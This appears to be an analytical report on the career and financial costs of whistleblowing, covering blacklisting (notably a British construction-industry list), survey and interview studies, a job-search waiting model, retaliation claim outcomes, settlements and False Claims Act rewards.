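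Whistleblowers who find a good next job may also lose it later, which a table of next jobs would not show. Wendy Addison, the treasurer of a South African health club company, reported suspicious transfers to the revenue authority and later fled to Britain. According to the University of Galway, an agency found her a senior role there, but after six months her new employer told her she was no longer welcome because of her earlier disclosure. She took cleaning and care work to get by, and eventually founded a company that trains organisations to listen to staff.

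Senior managers may find it hardest to get an equivalent job. None of the six in the career data is known to have moved to a job as good as the old one: two took worse jobs, three became self-employed, and the sixth's profile had too little information to judge. At the latest count, one had a better job and three had worse ones. Yet Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of the same research, write that managers "do not appear to incur substantial costs". That conclusion comes from the financial records and is hard to reconcile with the career profiles. There is good reason to expect senior people to struggle, because there are fewer posts at their level and boards can be choosy, but six people are too few to settle the question.

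### Leaving the industry

Among the whistleblowers with career profiles, 35% had moved to a different industry by their next job and 42% by their latest. Dey and colleagues note that ordinary job changes could explain some of these moves. Nearly all the drug company employees who exposed fraud left the industry.

For *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified from 17 False Claims Act suits against drug manufacturers. The suits had settled between January 2001 and March 2009, and the interviews typically lasted about 40 minutes. Of the interviewees, 22 had worked for the company they accused, and four were outsiders who had come across the fraud in the course of their own business.

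Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and 18 said the company pressured them in response to their complaints. Four described attempts to win them over, including one who said the company had tried to promote and bribe him. Others said the company changed their duties in ways that made sales targets impossible to meet, which gave it a pretext for firing them. One of them, a sales representative, said she was assigned more difficult doctors and more distant areas after she complained.

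Five of the 22 insiders described losing their job as part of this pressure, but after the settlements only two of the 22 still worked in the pharmaceutical industry. None of the four people who exposed fraud from outside the accused company had changed jobs. The journalists, who were also outsiders, kept their careers too.

In this study 20 of 22 left their industry, compared with fewer than half in the other, although both groups sued under the same law and in overlapping years. The difference may be partly because Kesselheim and colleagues asked about one fairly narrow industry, so a move from a drug company to a hospital would count as leaving. Fourteen of the insiders had also taken an active part in the government's investigation. Some recorded conversations with colleagues or copied company files, which probably made other drug companies reluctant to hire them.

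Every whistleblower in the study shared in a settlement, with a median of about $3 million, which complicates the comparison because some could afford never to work in the industry again. The money can't be the whole explanation, though, because the cases took 4.9 years on average and several people described ruin while they waited. One said that he couldn't get a job and eventually lost everything. The researchers interviewed only people whose cases had succeeded, and those whose cases failed may have done worse.

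Some people change fields deliberately. In Kenny and colleagues' survey, 29 of the 92 respondents had tried to retrain or get more education, and another four had retired early. The Galway collection includes James Shelton, who lost his job after reporting bribery at a company owned by Australia's central bank. He looked for full-time work for a few years, then stopped concentrating on finance and applied for posts that used his background in international relations. He became a senior manager at a university and later moved to a government innovation agency.

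Richard Bowen reported wrongdoing at two banks and returned to a banking career only after the first. In the 1980s he told directors and bank examiners about reckless energy lending at an Oklahoma bank, which fired him. He kept the matter quiet, and his reputation and contacts helped him get hired by other banks. Two decades later he warned senior executives at Citigroup about defective mortgages. He lost that job in early 2008, testified in public and spoke on national television. He then worked on a contract for a bank regulator and became a full-time professor about two years after leaving Citigroup. The publicity may have kept banks from hiring him, but 2008 was also a terrible year for any banker to look for work.

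Other stories in the collection fit the idea that publicity matters. Cathy Scharf helped the FBI uncover money laundering at a small bank in Utah, and neither that bank nor her next employer identified her as a whistleblower when she changed jobs. She stayed in banking and became a senior vice-president, and later employers who learned about her past praised her for it. A former anti-money-laundering officer at Wachovia, whom the collection calls Martin, could not find another bank job. In 2012 Thomson Reuters made him its head of financial crime and told him it wanted to employ a whistleblower. Both worked in fraud prevention, where having caught a fraud is a qualification. The University of Galway chose these people because their experiences might help others, so their success is weak evidence of how often careers recover.

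In an experiment with a large, nationally representative sample, Hersch and Viscusi (2026) found considerable opposition to calling back job applicants whom an employer had investigated for misconduct, even when the investigation had found none (*Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*). The experiment wasn't about whistleblowers, and survey participants may be harsher or kinder than hiring managers. But some employers respond to a report by investigating the person who made it, and that investigation may put off other employers even if it clears the whistleblower.

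## Blacklisting and informal retaliation in small professions

Blacklisting makes losing a job more damaging because other employers in the field also refuse to hire the worker. *Every Man a Capitalist* (Hemmings, 2013), a history of how British companies screened out workers they considered unsuitable, quotes a definition of blacklisting that covers only refusals based on information "held in some kind of database". That definition fits an industry with a secret list, but it leaves out refusals based on word of mouth in a profession so small that a few phone calls would reach most of the people who hire.

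The word "blacklisting" is also easy to apply too broadly. Suppose a hospital physicist loses her job after reporting falsified radiation checks, then applies to 12 other hospitals. Eight have no vacancy. One rejects everybody who left their last job without notice, and one prefers a candidate with a better reference. The other two reject her because they know about her report and fear she might report them too. Only those two have blacklisted her, though all 12 rejections probably look much the same to her.

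A hospital that turns down a whistleblower has blacklisted her if it would have hired her with the same CV and reference had she never reported anything. A hospital that doesn't know about the report can't have blacklisted her. But her old employer may have given her a lukewarm reference in retaliation, and if that lost her the job, the loss is still a harm caused by reporting. A fairer reference would fix that problem, but it wouldn't sway a hospital that objects to the report itself.

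John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who went to prison, described himself and other intelligence whistleblowers as "sort of blacklisted for life" in an interview with Bushnell in *The battle for the whistleblower*. He found work at a think tank after his release. He is shut out of intelligence work, but a criminal conviction would keep most people out of that field whether or not they were whistleblowers, so his exclusion could have happened without informal blacklisting.

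### How other employers find out

A written blacklist works through a middleman. One company gives the middleman a name, and the middleman records it and warns other companies that ask about that person. The applicant never deals with the middleman and may not know there is one. Unless somebody seizes or leaks the list, the applicant's only evidence in court is a string of rejections.

References are more visible, but it is hard to prove the motive behind them. Annie Norman, the Scottish nurse whose employer redeployed her nine times, raised concerns about staffing. Her line manager then expressed "no confidence in her practice", according to the University of Galway. A new employer who read that in a reference would have good reason to hesitate, because it is a judgement of her competence. To show that it was retaliation, Norman would have to prove that the manager didn't believe it, or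 wouldn't have written it about someone who had kept quiet. A reference that gives only dates of employment is even harder to challenge, since some employers write every reference that way.

Calls between managers leave the least evidence of blacklisting. Kenny and colleagues describe people passing on information by word of mouth so that whistleblowers never get an interview. Only the people on the call know what they said, so a whistleblower usually can't prove it unless one of them comes forward, at some risk to their own career.

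Retaliation can also hurt researchers who aren't applying for jobs. A conference organiser can leave someone off a list of speakers, and a reviewer can give a grant proposal a mediocre score. Funders reject many good proposals, and reviewers are often anonymous, so a rejection is weak evidence of retaliation. After five years with fewer talks and grants, the researcher has a weaker CV, and a university that has never heard of the whistleblowing may reject them on merit. The university's honest explanation wouldn't reveal the earlier retaliation.

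Recruiters can find out about a candidate's whistleblowing without hearing from the former employer. A recruiter who searches the candidate's name may find a news story or a court judgment and quietly move on to the next applicant. Suing over retaliation can therefore make the problem worse if it creates a public record. But a search can also help. Cathy Scharf, who had exposed money laundering at a bank in Utah, was already working at another bank when its new chief financial officer found an award she had won for it. He sent the news to the whole bank and praised her. A recruiter with 50 unfamiliar applicants might have reacted differently, though.

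The EU directive's presumption of retaliation does little to solve these problems of proof. It helps people who can show that they reported something and then suffered harm. But someone who doesn't know that a manager made a phone call can't name the person responsible, and may not know which of several rejections to challenge.

### The construction industry's secret list

The best documented case of blacklisting was exposed in February 2009, when investigators from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), raided a small company called The Consulting Association. Its owner, Ian Kerr, kept records on thousands of construction workers, many of whom belonged to unions or had raised health and safety concerns. The ICO's *Construction employment deny list* describes files containing names, addresses, newspaper cuttings and comments such as "ex-shop steward,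 definite problem". Hemmings puts the total at 3,213 names and 43 firms.

Construction firms sent Kerr the names of people they were considering, and he checked them against his records so that the firms could turn away anyone he had listed. Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal* puts the price at £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each person's details, and mentions reports that investigators had seized invoices for up to £7,500. If an invoice that large included the annual fee, the remaining £4,500 would have paid for about 2,000 checks. A firm that made that many checks was probably screening its workforce routinely, rather than looking up a few people it already distrusted.

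Dave Smith was one of the workers on the list. *All fired up* (2009), an article in the workplace safety campaign magazine *Hazards*, reports that his file clearly shows he was listed for speaking up about safety on building sites. Companies had fired him several times, and he had gone through years of hardship. Steve Acheson, an electrician quoted by the ICO, described what it was like: "You've got a job, then you haven't got a job."

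Many executives knew about the list. Hazards cites a report in *The Guardian* in which one of them called it "an open secret in the industry" and said that the firms' personnel directors met every year. Designing Buildings' *Blacklisting* notes that the workers had no way to appeal or correct a mistake. In November 2013, more than four years after the raid, the regulator wrote to about 1,200 people to tell them that they were on the list. Most of those listed still did not know, according to The Construction Index's *Information Commissioner reaches out to blacklist victims* (2013).

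The ICO, the regulator, said the list had operated for 15 years, according to the legal news service Out-Law, but its later account refers to a 30-year conspiracy. The longer figure may include the Economic League, an older blacklisting organisation where Kerr had worked and some of whose records he took over. Dozens of companies kept the list going until the ICO stopped it. A court fined Kerr £5,000, less than the annual fees he received from two firms. In 2016, construction firms agreed to a settlement worth millions of pounds with three unions.

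The case proves that organised blacklisting happens, but not how often it happens to whistleblowers. Some of the 3,213 people listed had reported dangerous sites, while others had only been active in a union. The number of names also doesn't show how many jobs each person lost, and a listed worker lost no work if no subscriber looked them up.

Construction is also a huge industry, so a worker who annoyed one site manager should have been able to find work elsewhere. Kerr's list took away that advantage by letting managers learn, for £2.20, what someone in a small profession might hear from a colleague. A secret list is most useful in large industries, where word of mouth is unreliable, so the lack of a known list in a small profession is not very reassuring.

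### How many whistleblowers say it happened to them

Of the 92 people in Kenny and colleagues' survey, 77 said whether employers in their industry had blacklisted them. Among those who answered, 63.6% reported "formal" blacklisting, meaning they had come across written proof, 20.8% reported "informal" blacklisting, meaning the proof was verbal, and 28.6% reported none.

These shares add up to 113%, because some people gave more than one answer. They correspond to 49, 16 and 22 people, or 87 answers from 77 respondents. If nobody answered both yes and no, the groups were:

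| Answer | People | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof only | 39 | 51% |
| Written and verbal proof | 10 | 13% |
| Verbal proof only | 6 | 8% |
| Not blacklisted | 22 | 29% |

Of the respondents who answered the question, 55 (71%) said employers had blacklisted them. The two published percentages add up to 84% because both include the same ten people. Another 15 respondents didn't answer, so the share of the whole sample could be between 60% and 76%.

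Written proof was three times as common as verbal proof, which is surprising because a phone call is easier and safer than a letter. Respondents probably interpreted "written proof" broadly. An email between two managers would count, and some people may have included a damaging reference or a note in a personnel file. Many respondents were also public servants, whose employers tend to keep a lot of records. These answers therefore don't show that 64% of respondents were on a list like Kerr's.

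Some respondents may have mistaken employers' ordinary caution for blacklisting, particularly after a long search for work. Others may have been blacklisted but answered no because they had suspicions but no proof. Before 2009, most of the people in Kerr's files could honestly have said they had no written proof.

The survey's recruitment through advocacy groups matters more, because people who can't find work have more reason to contact such groups. If blacklisted whistleblowers were five times as likely as others who had left their role to end up in the survey, the 71% would be consistent with a true rate of about one in three. The real ratio is unknown. The survey does show that blacklisting is a common complaint among people whose cases went badly enough for them to leave.

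### Scientists who reported research misconduct

Science is a useful test because researchers in the same specialty often review each other's papers and grant proposals. In the 1990s the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which polices federally funded biomedical research, hired the Research Triangle Institute to study what happened to scientists who reported misconduct. The *ORI Newsletter* explained that anecdotes suggested some of these scientists were risking their careers.

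The institute surveyed 68 whistleblowers in a study published in 1995. It also surveyed 54 scientists from separate cases whom investigators had cleared of misconduct. The Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity* gives these results:

| Reported experience | Whistleblowers (68) | Cleared scientists (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Some harm | more than two-thirds | three in five |
| Ostracism by colleagues | one in four | one in five |
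| Research funding | one in five lost support | one in six lost funding or had applications delayed |

The whistleblowers and the cleared scientists fared similarly. Their rates of funding problems differ by about three percentage points, with a margin of error of around 14 points because the groups are so small. Some of the harm may therefore come from being involved in a misconduct case at all, on either side. Several of the cleared scientists said they were no longer invited to present at research meetings or had trouble getting papers cleared for publication. They hadn't reported anybody, so when invitations stop after a whistleblower's report, it isn't necessarily punishment for reporting. But the cleared scientists are an imperfect comparison group because they had problems of their own.

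Nearly a third of the whistleblowers reported no negative consequences. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* puts the share with serious consequences, such as dismissal, at about 10%. In the longer run, most of the whistleblowers reported little effect on their careers or professional activities. Three-quarters of those who had experienced retaliation said they wouldn't hesitate to report misconduct again. Even among those whose careers had suffered most, fewer than 18% said they would be unwilling to do so.

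Those results are much milder than Kenny and colleagues', and the samples explain much of the difference. The institute's survey didn't require whistleblowers to have left their jobs, and it didn't recruit them from support groups. But according to the *Los Angeles Times*, investigators had upheld all their allegations, while about 70% of the cases that reached the federal office ended with the accused cleared. A scientist whose allegation fails may well have a much harder time, since colleagues can then call them mistaken or malicious. So the survey is a reasonable guide for somebody with strong evidence, but too optimistic for somebody whose evidence might not convince a committee.

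Whistleblowers' problems were most likely to arise during the investigation, when two in five were pressured to drop their allegations or faced counter-accusations. If blacklisting were the main danger, we would expect more of the trouble to come later, when they applied for jobs and grants. Whistleblowers did worst in high-profile cases in the basic sciences, where officials appeared to put their institution's interests first. In those cases, many people outside the institution would also have known who made the allegation.

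Junior researchers have more to fear because they rely on a few senior people. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* describes a doctoral student who believed that her boss had engaged in questionable practices for years. She said nothing because she feared she wouldn't be able to finish her PhD, and she didn't expect the university to support her. Twelve respondents in the same study said they didn't act because they feared personal consequences. People who keep quiet for this reason are missing from surveys of whistleblowers, so the 68 whistleblowers the institute surveyed may have been better protected than the typical witness to misconduct.

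Universities can reduce that dependence. RealClearInvestigations' *Fraud Hunters Sniffing Out Bogus Science* (2025) reports that an official at Northwestern University has helped whistleblowers find posts in other labs before telling the accused about an inquiry. The whistleblower then already has a new supervisor when the old one learns of the inquiry. This may not protect whistleblowers from reviewers at other universities who are friends of the accused.

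Winning in court doesn't necessarily repair a research career, because a court can order a university to pay damages but can't make other researchers want to work with the whistleblower. The Scientist's *Veteran whistleblowers advise other would-be ethical resisters to carefully weigh personal consequences* describes Carolyn Phinney, who won $1.246 million in court but was still unemployed.

Almost all the numbers on scientists come from the 1990s. In *A pilot study of universities' willingness to solicit whistleblowers*, Byrn, Redman and Merz noted that more than two decades had passed since the only interview study of whistleblowers in academic research. They contacted officials at 25 universities and other institutions to see whether those officials would help recruit participants for a new study. Research has changed since the 1990s, and looking up a colleague's name online is now much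 easier.

### Doctors, nurses and bankers

Most doctors and nurses in Britain work for the National Health Service, which makes them unusually dependent on one system. But it has many separate hospitals and local organisations, so they can sometimes leave a hostile manager without leaving the system. Norman stayed with the same regional health board throughout. Her past didn't come up in the interviews for the permanent post she eventually got, and her new colleagues admired her when they learned about it. The hostility seems to have been local, which fits informal retaliation by particular managers better than blacklisting. Kim Holt's return to her London clinic under a new organisation also suggests that the hostility she faced was local.

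*Retaliation for Whistleblowing*, a study of people who return to work for the employer they reported, argues that reinstatement can succeed in a wide range of circumstances and that courts should be readier to order it. Reinstatement is particularly valuable in a small profession because the whistleblower doesn't have to persuade another employer to hire them, but it also puts them back among people who may resent them. The health service has piloted a scheme that offers career coaching, financial advice and mediation to primary care staff who suffered after raising concerns. Coaching can help someone explain a gap in their CV, but it won't do much to stop one manager from privately warning another about them.

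These cases don't show how often British doctors are shut out of work after reporting, and broader medical research has the same weakness. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review covering low- and middle-income countries, found information on the consequences of whistleblowing in only eight of its 22 sources. Those eight describe demotions, psychiatric referrals and stalled careers, and a psychiatric referral could follow a doctor from job to job.

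The evidence on finance also consists mostly of individual histories. Before their survey, Kenny and colleagues analysed 24 cases from their earlier projects, but these covered health, social care, insurance and IT subcontracting as well as banking. The cases of two bankers in the Galway collection, Scharf and Richard Bowen, at least suggest what allows whistleblowers to keep working in their field.

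Besides keeping her report secret, Scharf arranged her next job before leaving the Utah bank, so she had no gap to explain. Bowen had no job waiting when the Oklahoma bank fired him, but government examiners praised him and severely criticised the bank's management, and regulators closed the bank two years later. Another bank that asked about him could have learned that he had been right. Since his public dispute with Citigroup, he has warned that reporting wrongdoing means "probably blowing up your career" in that industry. He had begun teaching a night class before Citigroup dismissed him, which gave him a way into another profession.

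### How the number of employers changes the wait

A simple model shows why the size of a field matters. Suppose job offers arrive at random, and that each employer still willing to hire someone makes them the same average number of offers a year. Then:

*expected wait in years = 1 ÷ (offers per employer per year × employers still open)*

If a specialist has ten possible employers and each makes an average of 0.2 offers a year, the specialist can expect two offers a year and a six-month wait for the first. If three employers refuse to consider the specialist, the other seven make 1.4 offers a year between them, and the expected wait rises to 8.6 months. In a field with 100 employers that each make 0.02 offers a year, the expected wait is also six months, but three refusals raise it only to about 6.2 months.

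| Employers in the field | Employers who refuse | Expected wait | Chance of no offer within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6 months | 14% |
| 10 | 3 | 8.6 months | 25% |
| 10 | 8 | 2.5 years | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 6 months | 14% |
| 100 | 3 | 6.2 months | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 2.5 years | 67% |

What matters is the share of employers who refuse:

*expected wait = usual wait ÷ (1 − share who refuse)*

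A small field is more dangerous for a whistleblower because three angry managers make up a larger share of it, and because news of a report is more likely to reach everyone. Kerr's list could shut workers out of a large industry by warning dozens of firms at once. Each additional employer that refuses to hire a whistleblower also lengthens the job search by more than the last. If a search usually takes six months, it takes six months longer when half of all employers refuse. An increase from 80% to 90% of employers refusing adds two and a half years.

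Blacklisting is hard to prove partly because, as the last column of the table shows, 14% of people will wait more than a year through bad luck even if no employer refuses to hire them. Suppose that one whistleblower in ten faces eight refusals in the ten-employer field and the others face none. If a whistleblower has gone a year without an offer, the chance that they were blacklisted rises from 10% to about 35%. They have good reason to be suspicious, but bad luck is still the more likely explanation.

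A weak reference can produce the same wait as a blacklist. If it makes all ten employers half as likely to make an offer, the expected wait doubles to a year, just as it would if five employers refused outright. Researchers therefore can't identify blacklisting from the length of unemployment alone. The average time out of work in Kenny and colleagues' survey was about two years. In this model, three-quarters of employers would have to refuse to produce a wait that long, but illness, a lawsuit or a shortage of suitable jobs could also explain it.

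The model leaves out a lot. Real employers differ in size, and they copy each other, so one refusal can lead to several more. A long gap on a CV may put off employers who have never heard of the report, which would make the wait longer than the formula predicts. The formula also treats all offers as equally good, so a desperate specialist who accepted a much worse job after three months would appear to have lost little.

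Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. People can move abroad or change fields, and some employers actively want whistleblowers. Kenny and colleagues found several organisations willing to hire them, but little coordination between those organisations. Refusals may also be temporary. *Resistance Will Be Futile* (2020) argues that being a whistleblower can be a temporary identity and that its stigma doesn't have to be permanent. That would make a large difference in a small field. If the eight employers who refused the specialist all relented after a year, the expected wait would fall from 2.5 years to about 14 months.

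## Lost earnings, legal costs and rewards

The two main estimates of how much money whistleblowers lose differ widely. Dey and colleagues studied employees who had sued under the False Claims Act and estimated a lasting income loss of no more than $6,500 a year. Kenny and colleagues surveyed people who had left their role and estimated an average cost of about $32,600 a year.

| | Dey and colleagues | Kenny and colleagues |
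|---|---|---|
| People | 86 employees who sued, each matched to a colleague | 92 people who had left their role |
| Cost measured | Fall in the median income of the person's neighbourhood | Lost earnings plus new expenses, by the person's own account |
| Average cost per year | $5,500 to $6,500 | £24,817 ($32,580) |
| Same, among people who lost earnings | not reported | £58,114 ($76,291) |
| Average total cost | not reported | £216,987 ($284,585) |
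| Same, among people who lost earnings | not reported | £483,654 ($634,936) |

The estimates differ partly because the second includes lawyers' bills, medical treatment and retraining. But the first is probably too low for most people who lose their jobs, and the second is too high for most of the people it covers.

### Why $6,500 a year is probably too low

In the year after the suit, whistleblowers' neighbourhood income was 7.3% lower than their co-workers' histories would predict, according to Dey and colleagues. The gap was 8.1% over five years and 8.6% over ten, so the loss doesn't seem to fade.

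However, this measure misses any loss that doesn't make somebody move, and the biggest omission is probably time out of work. The researchers use $50,600 a year as a typical salary at a publicly traded company. At that salary, the average gap of 1.1 years between jobs costs about $56,000, which is more than eight years' worth of the measured loss.

The researchers also compared the years before and after each suit, which is a problem because a whistleblower may lose their job long before or after suing. James Hicks warned a manager at the software company PeopleSoft that it was hiding discounts from the government. He lost his job in January 2000, and the court received his suit in March 2003. The three years before his suit came after he lost his job, so comparing them with the years after the suit would understate his loss. Robert Harris sued JPMorgan Chase in December 2006 and said the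 bank fired him in January 2010, so the first three years after his suit came before his dismissal.

The ten-year result also looks more precise than it is. Its margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the one-year result, although both cover the same 86 pairs. The extra precision comes from counting each person once a year for up to 20 years. Somebody who moves to a cheaper area in the second year and stays there adds eight more records of the same move. The researchers calculated the margin by grouping records by year rather than by person, so it doesn't account for this repetition.

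Dey and colleagues found that over ten years, neighbourhood income was 9.5% lower for rank-and-file employees and 7.8% lower for middle managers. These figures are close, although they write in their short summary that rank-and-file employees bear most of the costs. Senior managers' neighbourhood income was 3.5% higher, but that result comes from only 120 yearly records. At 20 records per person, that is three whistleblowers and three colleagues.

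Whistleblowers were also more likely to face a lien (a creditor's legal claim on their property) or a court judgment ordering them to pay money. The increase was 7.7 percentage points in the first year and averaged 2.1 points a year over ten years. That adds up to about 21 extra judgments or liens for every 100 whistleblowers, though Dey and colleagues call the longer-term increase modest.

Researchers found no clear rise in bankruptcy after whistleblowers sued, but they could easily have missed one. Before suing, about 1.4% of whistleblowers went bankrupt in an average year. The estimated increase was 0.6 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the data are consistent with even a doubling of the rate.

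### Why £216,987 is not a typical cost

The average total cost in Kenny and colleagues' survey was a little under nine times the average yearly cost, so respondents had built up these losses over a long time. A minority of respondents account for most of the money. Thirty-nine people had total costs above £100,000, including 18 above £500,000 and four above £1 million. The other 53, or 58% of the sample, had costs of £100,000 or less, so the median was at most £100,000, less than half the average.

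Forty people said their earnings had fallen. If they lost £483,654 each on average, their losses come to about £19.3 million, out of roughly £20 million for all 92 respondents. The other 52 had average costs of about £12,000. But 32 of them didn't give their earnings both before and after the disclosure, so some may have lost income that isn't included in the total.

In the survey, 60 people gave their earnings before and after whistleblowing, and 40 of them (67%) were earning less afterwards, but the average size of the loss is unclear. Kenny and colleagues also give 67% as the average fall in earnings, which can't be right for all 60. Nine people had no change and 11 were earning more, so the other 40 would have had to lose more than their entire income on average. The 67% could be the average fall among those 40, in which case the average for all 60 was below 45%, or it could be the share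 of people who lost income, repeated by mistake.

The survey has no comparison group, so its estimate of lost earnings could be too high or too low. The total adds lost earnings to new expenses, and the researchers don't mention subtracting settlements or rewards. The total also leaves out future earnings, which may be the largest loss for a 40-year-old who can't return to their profession.

A rough calculation brings the two studies' results closer together. Adding the $56,000 for time out of work to ten years of losing $6,500 a year gives $121,000 before legal bills, though this may count some losses twice in the first year or two. That total is close to £100,000 (about $132,000), and more than half of the survey's respondents reported a cost no higher than that. For a mid-career employee who loses a job and finds another, a cost of about this size is more believable than either study's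 headline figure.

### Legal bills and unpaid work

Frank, one of the whistleblowers Kenny and colleagues interviewed, said that his lawyer wanted $20,000 in advance and charged $500 an hour. The advance would have paid for 40 hours of work. Forty people in the survey estimated their total legal costs:

| Legal costs | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £1,000 | 5 | 13% |
| £1,000 to £10,000 | 12 | 30% |
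| £10,000 to £100,000 | 13 | 32% |
| £100,000 to £1 million | 8 | 20% |
| Over £1 million | 2 | 5% |

The median is between £10,000 and £100,000, probably towards the lower end, since 17 of the 40 spent less than £10,000. The average would be misleading because the two largest bills alone would add at least £50,000 to it. The 52 people who gave no estimate may include many who never hired a lawyer, so the table is a better guide for someone who expects to go to court.

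Lawyers waived some or all of their legal fees for 14 respondents, unions paid for four, and non-profit organisations helped three. Four others had to pay court costs, which averaged £15,000. Respondents who retrained spent an average of £16,035 on it. The most common amount spent on travelling to advocacy organisations and attending support groups was about £2,000.

Legal costs can begin before any dispute. In interviews for GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), some specialists who advise employees and companies said that employees may have to pay a lawyer just to find out what their contracts allow them to report, and that the expense may put them off reporting.

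Whistleblowing itself takes a lot of time. Whistleblowers have to learn employment law, assemble evidence, and brief lawyers, journalists and politicians. Many are fighting their employer's retaliation while trying to stop the original wrongdoing. In *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing*, Kenny and Fotaki argue that this work should count as labour. Thomas, another interviewee, called whistleblowing "an unpaid job".

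Of the 61 people who estimated their hours, two had spent fewer than 100, 35 between 100 and 1,000, 22 between 1,000 and 10,000, and two more than 10,000. A thousand hours is 25 weeks of full-time work, and 10,000 is nearly five years.

At the hourly equivalent of a $50,600 salary, 1,000 hours are worth about $24,000. Adding that to an unemployed whistleblower's lost earnings would count the same hours twice. But somebody who keeps their job and spends every evening on the case loses $24,000 worth of free time that doesn't appear in any measure of income.

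### How retaliation claims end

American whistleblowers can take many retaliation complaints to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, which investigates them for free. It closed 3,649 cases in fiscal year 2023. The last column covers cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of corporate fraud.

| Outcome | All cases | Sarbanes-Oxley cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the employer probably retaliated | 23 (0.6%) | 2 (2%) |
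| Settlement | 868 (24%) | 17 (15%) |
| Dismissal of the complaint | 2,154 (59%) | 73 (64%) |
| Withdrawal by the worker | 562 (15%) | 10 (9%) |
| Move to a federal court | 42 (1%) | 12 (11%) |

About one worker in four got a settlement or a finding in their favour, and 97% of those successes were settlements. Findings for the worker have become rarer. Between 2008 and 2018, OSHA found for the worker in 559 of 30,485 cases, or 1.8%, three times the share in 2023. About the same share of cases settled in both periods, so the drop is probably not just the result of employers settling more of the strongest cases. The totals can't be used to tell whether complaints had become weaker or investigators stricter.

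The one-in-four success rate also covers only cases that passed an initial screening. In the 2025 fiscal year, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. If a quarter of those cases end well for the worker, about 6% of complaints succeed. Many of the rejected complaints belonged with another agency, though, so 6% is too low for someone who files a valid claim with the right agency.

The agency reports how long its open cases have been waiting, not how long cases take to finish. In 2025 the average open case was 151 days old, down from 187 a year earlier. If cases arrived steadily and all took the same time, the average open case would be halfway through, so a full investigation would take about 300 days. Under some laws, a worker who has waited 180 or 210 days for a final decision can take the case to federal court. Going to court may be quicker, but the worker then needs a lawyer.

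Waiting times could change again. In its 2027 budget request, OSHA asked to cut its whistleblower staff from 114 to 76 and to move 24 of the 25 laws it enforces to a new civil rights office. It argued that enforcing those 24 laws had slowed its safety cases.

Whistleblowers who win a retaliation case can recover more than their lost pay. Besides reinstatement and back pay, remedies in OSHA cases can include legal fees and a neutral reference, according to GAO. Someone who reported a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, can sue for double back pay with interest. For a person who earned $50,600 a year and was out of work for 1.1 years, that would be about $111,000 before interest.

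In Britain, whistleblowers have to bring their own claims to an employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so a whistleblower can win and still lose money. Angela, who was interviewed for a study by Kenny and colleagues, had moved back in with her parents at 53. She said that winning a case requires good health, all the evidence, enough money and years of your life.

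### Settlements and silence clauses

In a settlement, the whistleblower drops the claim in return for money or something else of value from the employer. The employer often wants silence as well. A non-disclosure agreement stops the whistleblower from revealing certain information, and a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company.

Accepting a settlement can be sensible. Suppose an employer offers $60,000 now, and the alternative is a 25% chance of winning $200,000 in three years after paying $30,000 in legal fees. Going to court is worth $20,000 on average, so the settlement is much better financially, even for somebody with a strong moral case. Kenny and colleagues found that financial pressure led some whistleblowers and their lawyers to seek a settlement instead of continuing to fight the wrongdoing. Some were disappointed to learn afterwards that the employer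 would neither admit what it had done nor apologise.

American regulators limit what a silence clause can cover. GAO reports that OSHA won't approve a settlement, or close the case, if the agreement stops the worker from reporting to the government in future. The SEC prohibits companies from impeding reports to it. It took action over this 11 times in the 2024 fiscal year, the most since its whistleblower programme began, and its largest penalty has been $18 million. But the SEC can't reverse a worker's firing, and these rules protect reports to the government, not interviews with journalists.

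A clause with no legal force can also keep people quiet. Specialists told GAO that courts will probably not enforce very broad agreements, but that employees may not know this. The employees least able to pay for legal advice are therefore the most likely to obey a clause that a court would probably not enforce.

Silence clauses also make financial losses harder to study. A whistleblower who has promised not to discuss a settlement may refuse to take part in a survey, or may report their legal bills and leave out the payment. Either would make whistleblowers' losses look larger than they are.

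### Whether rewards make up for the loss

Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the US Justice Department joins the suit, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. Dey and colleagues estimate that the average whistleblower can expect about $140,000, and they conclude that this seems to compensate for lost income. They calculated it as follows:

*18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000*

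A loss of $6,500 a year for 20 years comes to $130,000. Money lost later matters less than money lost now, so discounting future losses by 3% a year reduces the total to about $97,000. On these figures, the expected reward covers the loss.

But the formula seems to count failed suits twice. The full list of 5,138 suits produced $18.3 billion in settlements, which is about $3.6 million per suit when the suits that brought nothing are included. The $3.8 million is so close to this that it must also include the failures, and multiplying it by 18.5% removes them again. Among employees whose suits did settle, the average settlement was $15.6 million. Counting failures only once gives a much larger expected reward:

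| Method | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 18.5% × $3.8 million × 20% | $140,000 |
| Per suit | $18.3 billion ÷ 5,138 × 20% | $712,000 |
| Per whistleblower, since some suits have several | $18.3 billion ÷ 6,828 × 20% | $536,000 |
| Rewards the government reports, per suit, 1987 to 2018 | $7 billion ÷ 12,643 | $554,000 |

The last row is a useful check because it is based on actual rewards rather than an assumed 20% share. The average reward was probably around $500,000 or more, several times what Dey and colleagues calculated.

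Most whistleblowers who sued received no reward. If 18.5% of suits settle, about four in five bring no money. Among employees whose court documents the researchers could read, 27% had suits that settled. The settlements also varied widely in size. Suits filed in 2003 made up 5% of the total but brought in 23% of the money. PeopleSoft settled Hicks's case for $98.5 million, so his share would have been between about $15 million and $25 million. The case of the woman who reported a road builder's inflated bills settled for $500,000, which would have given her between $75,000 and $125,000.

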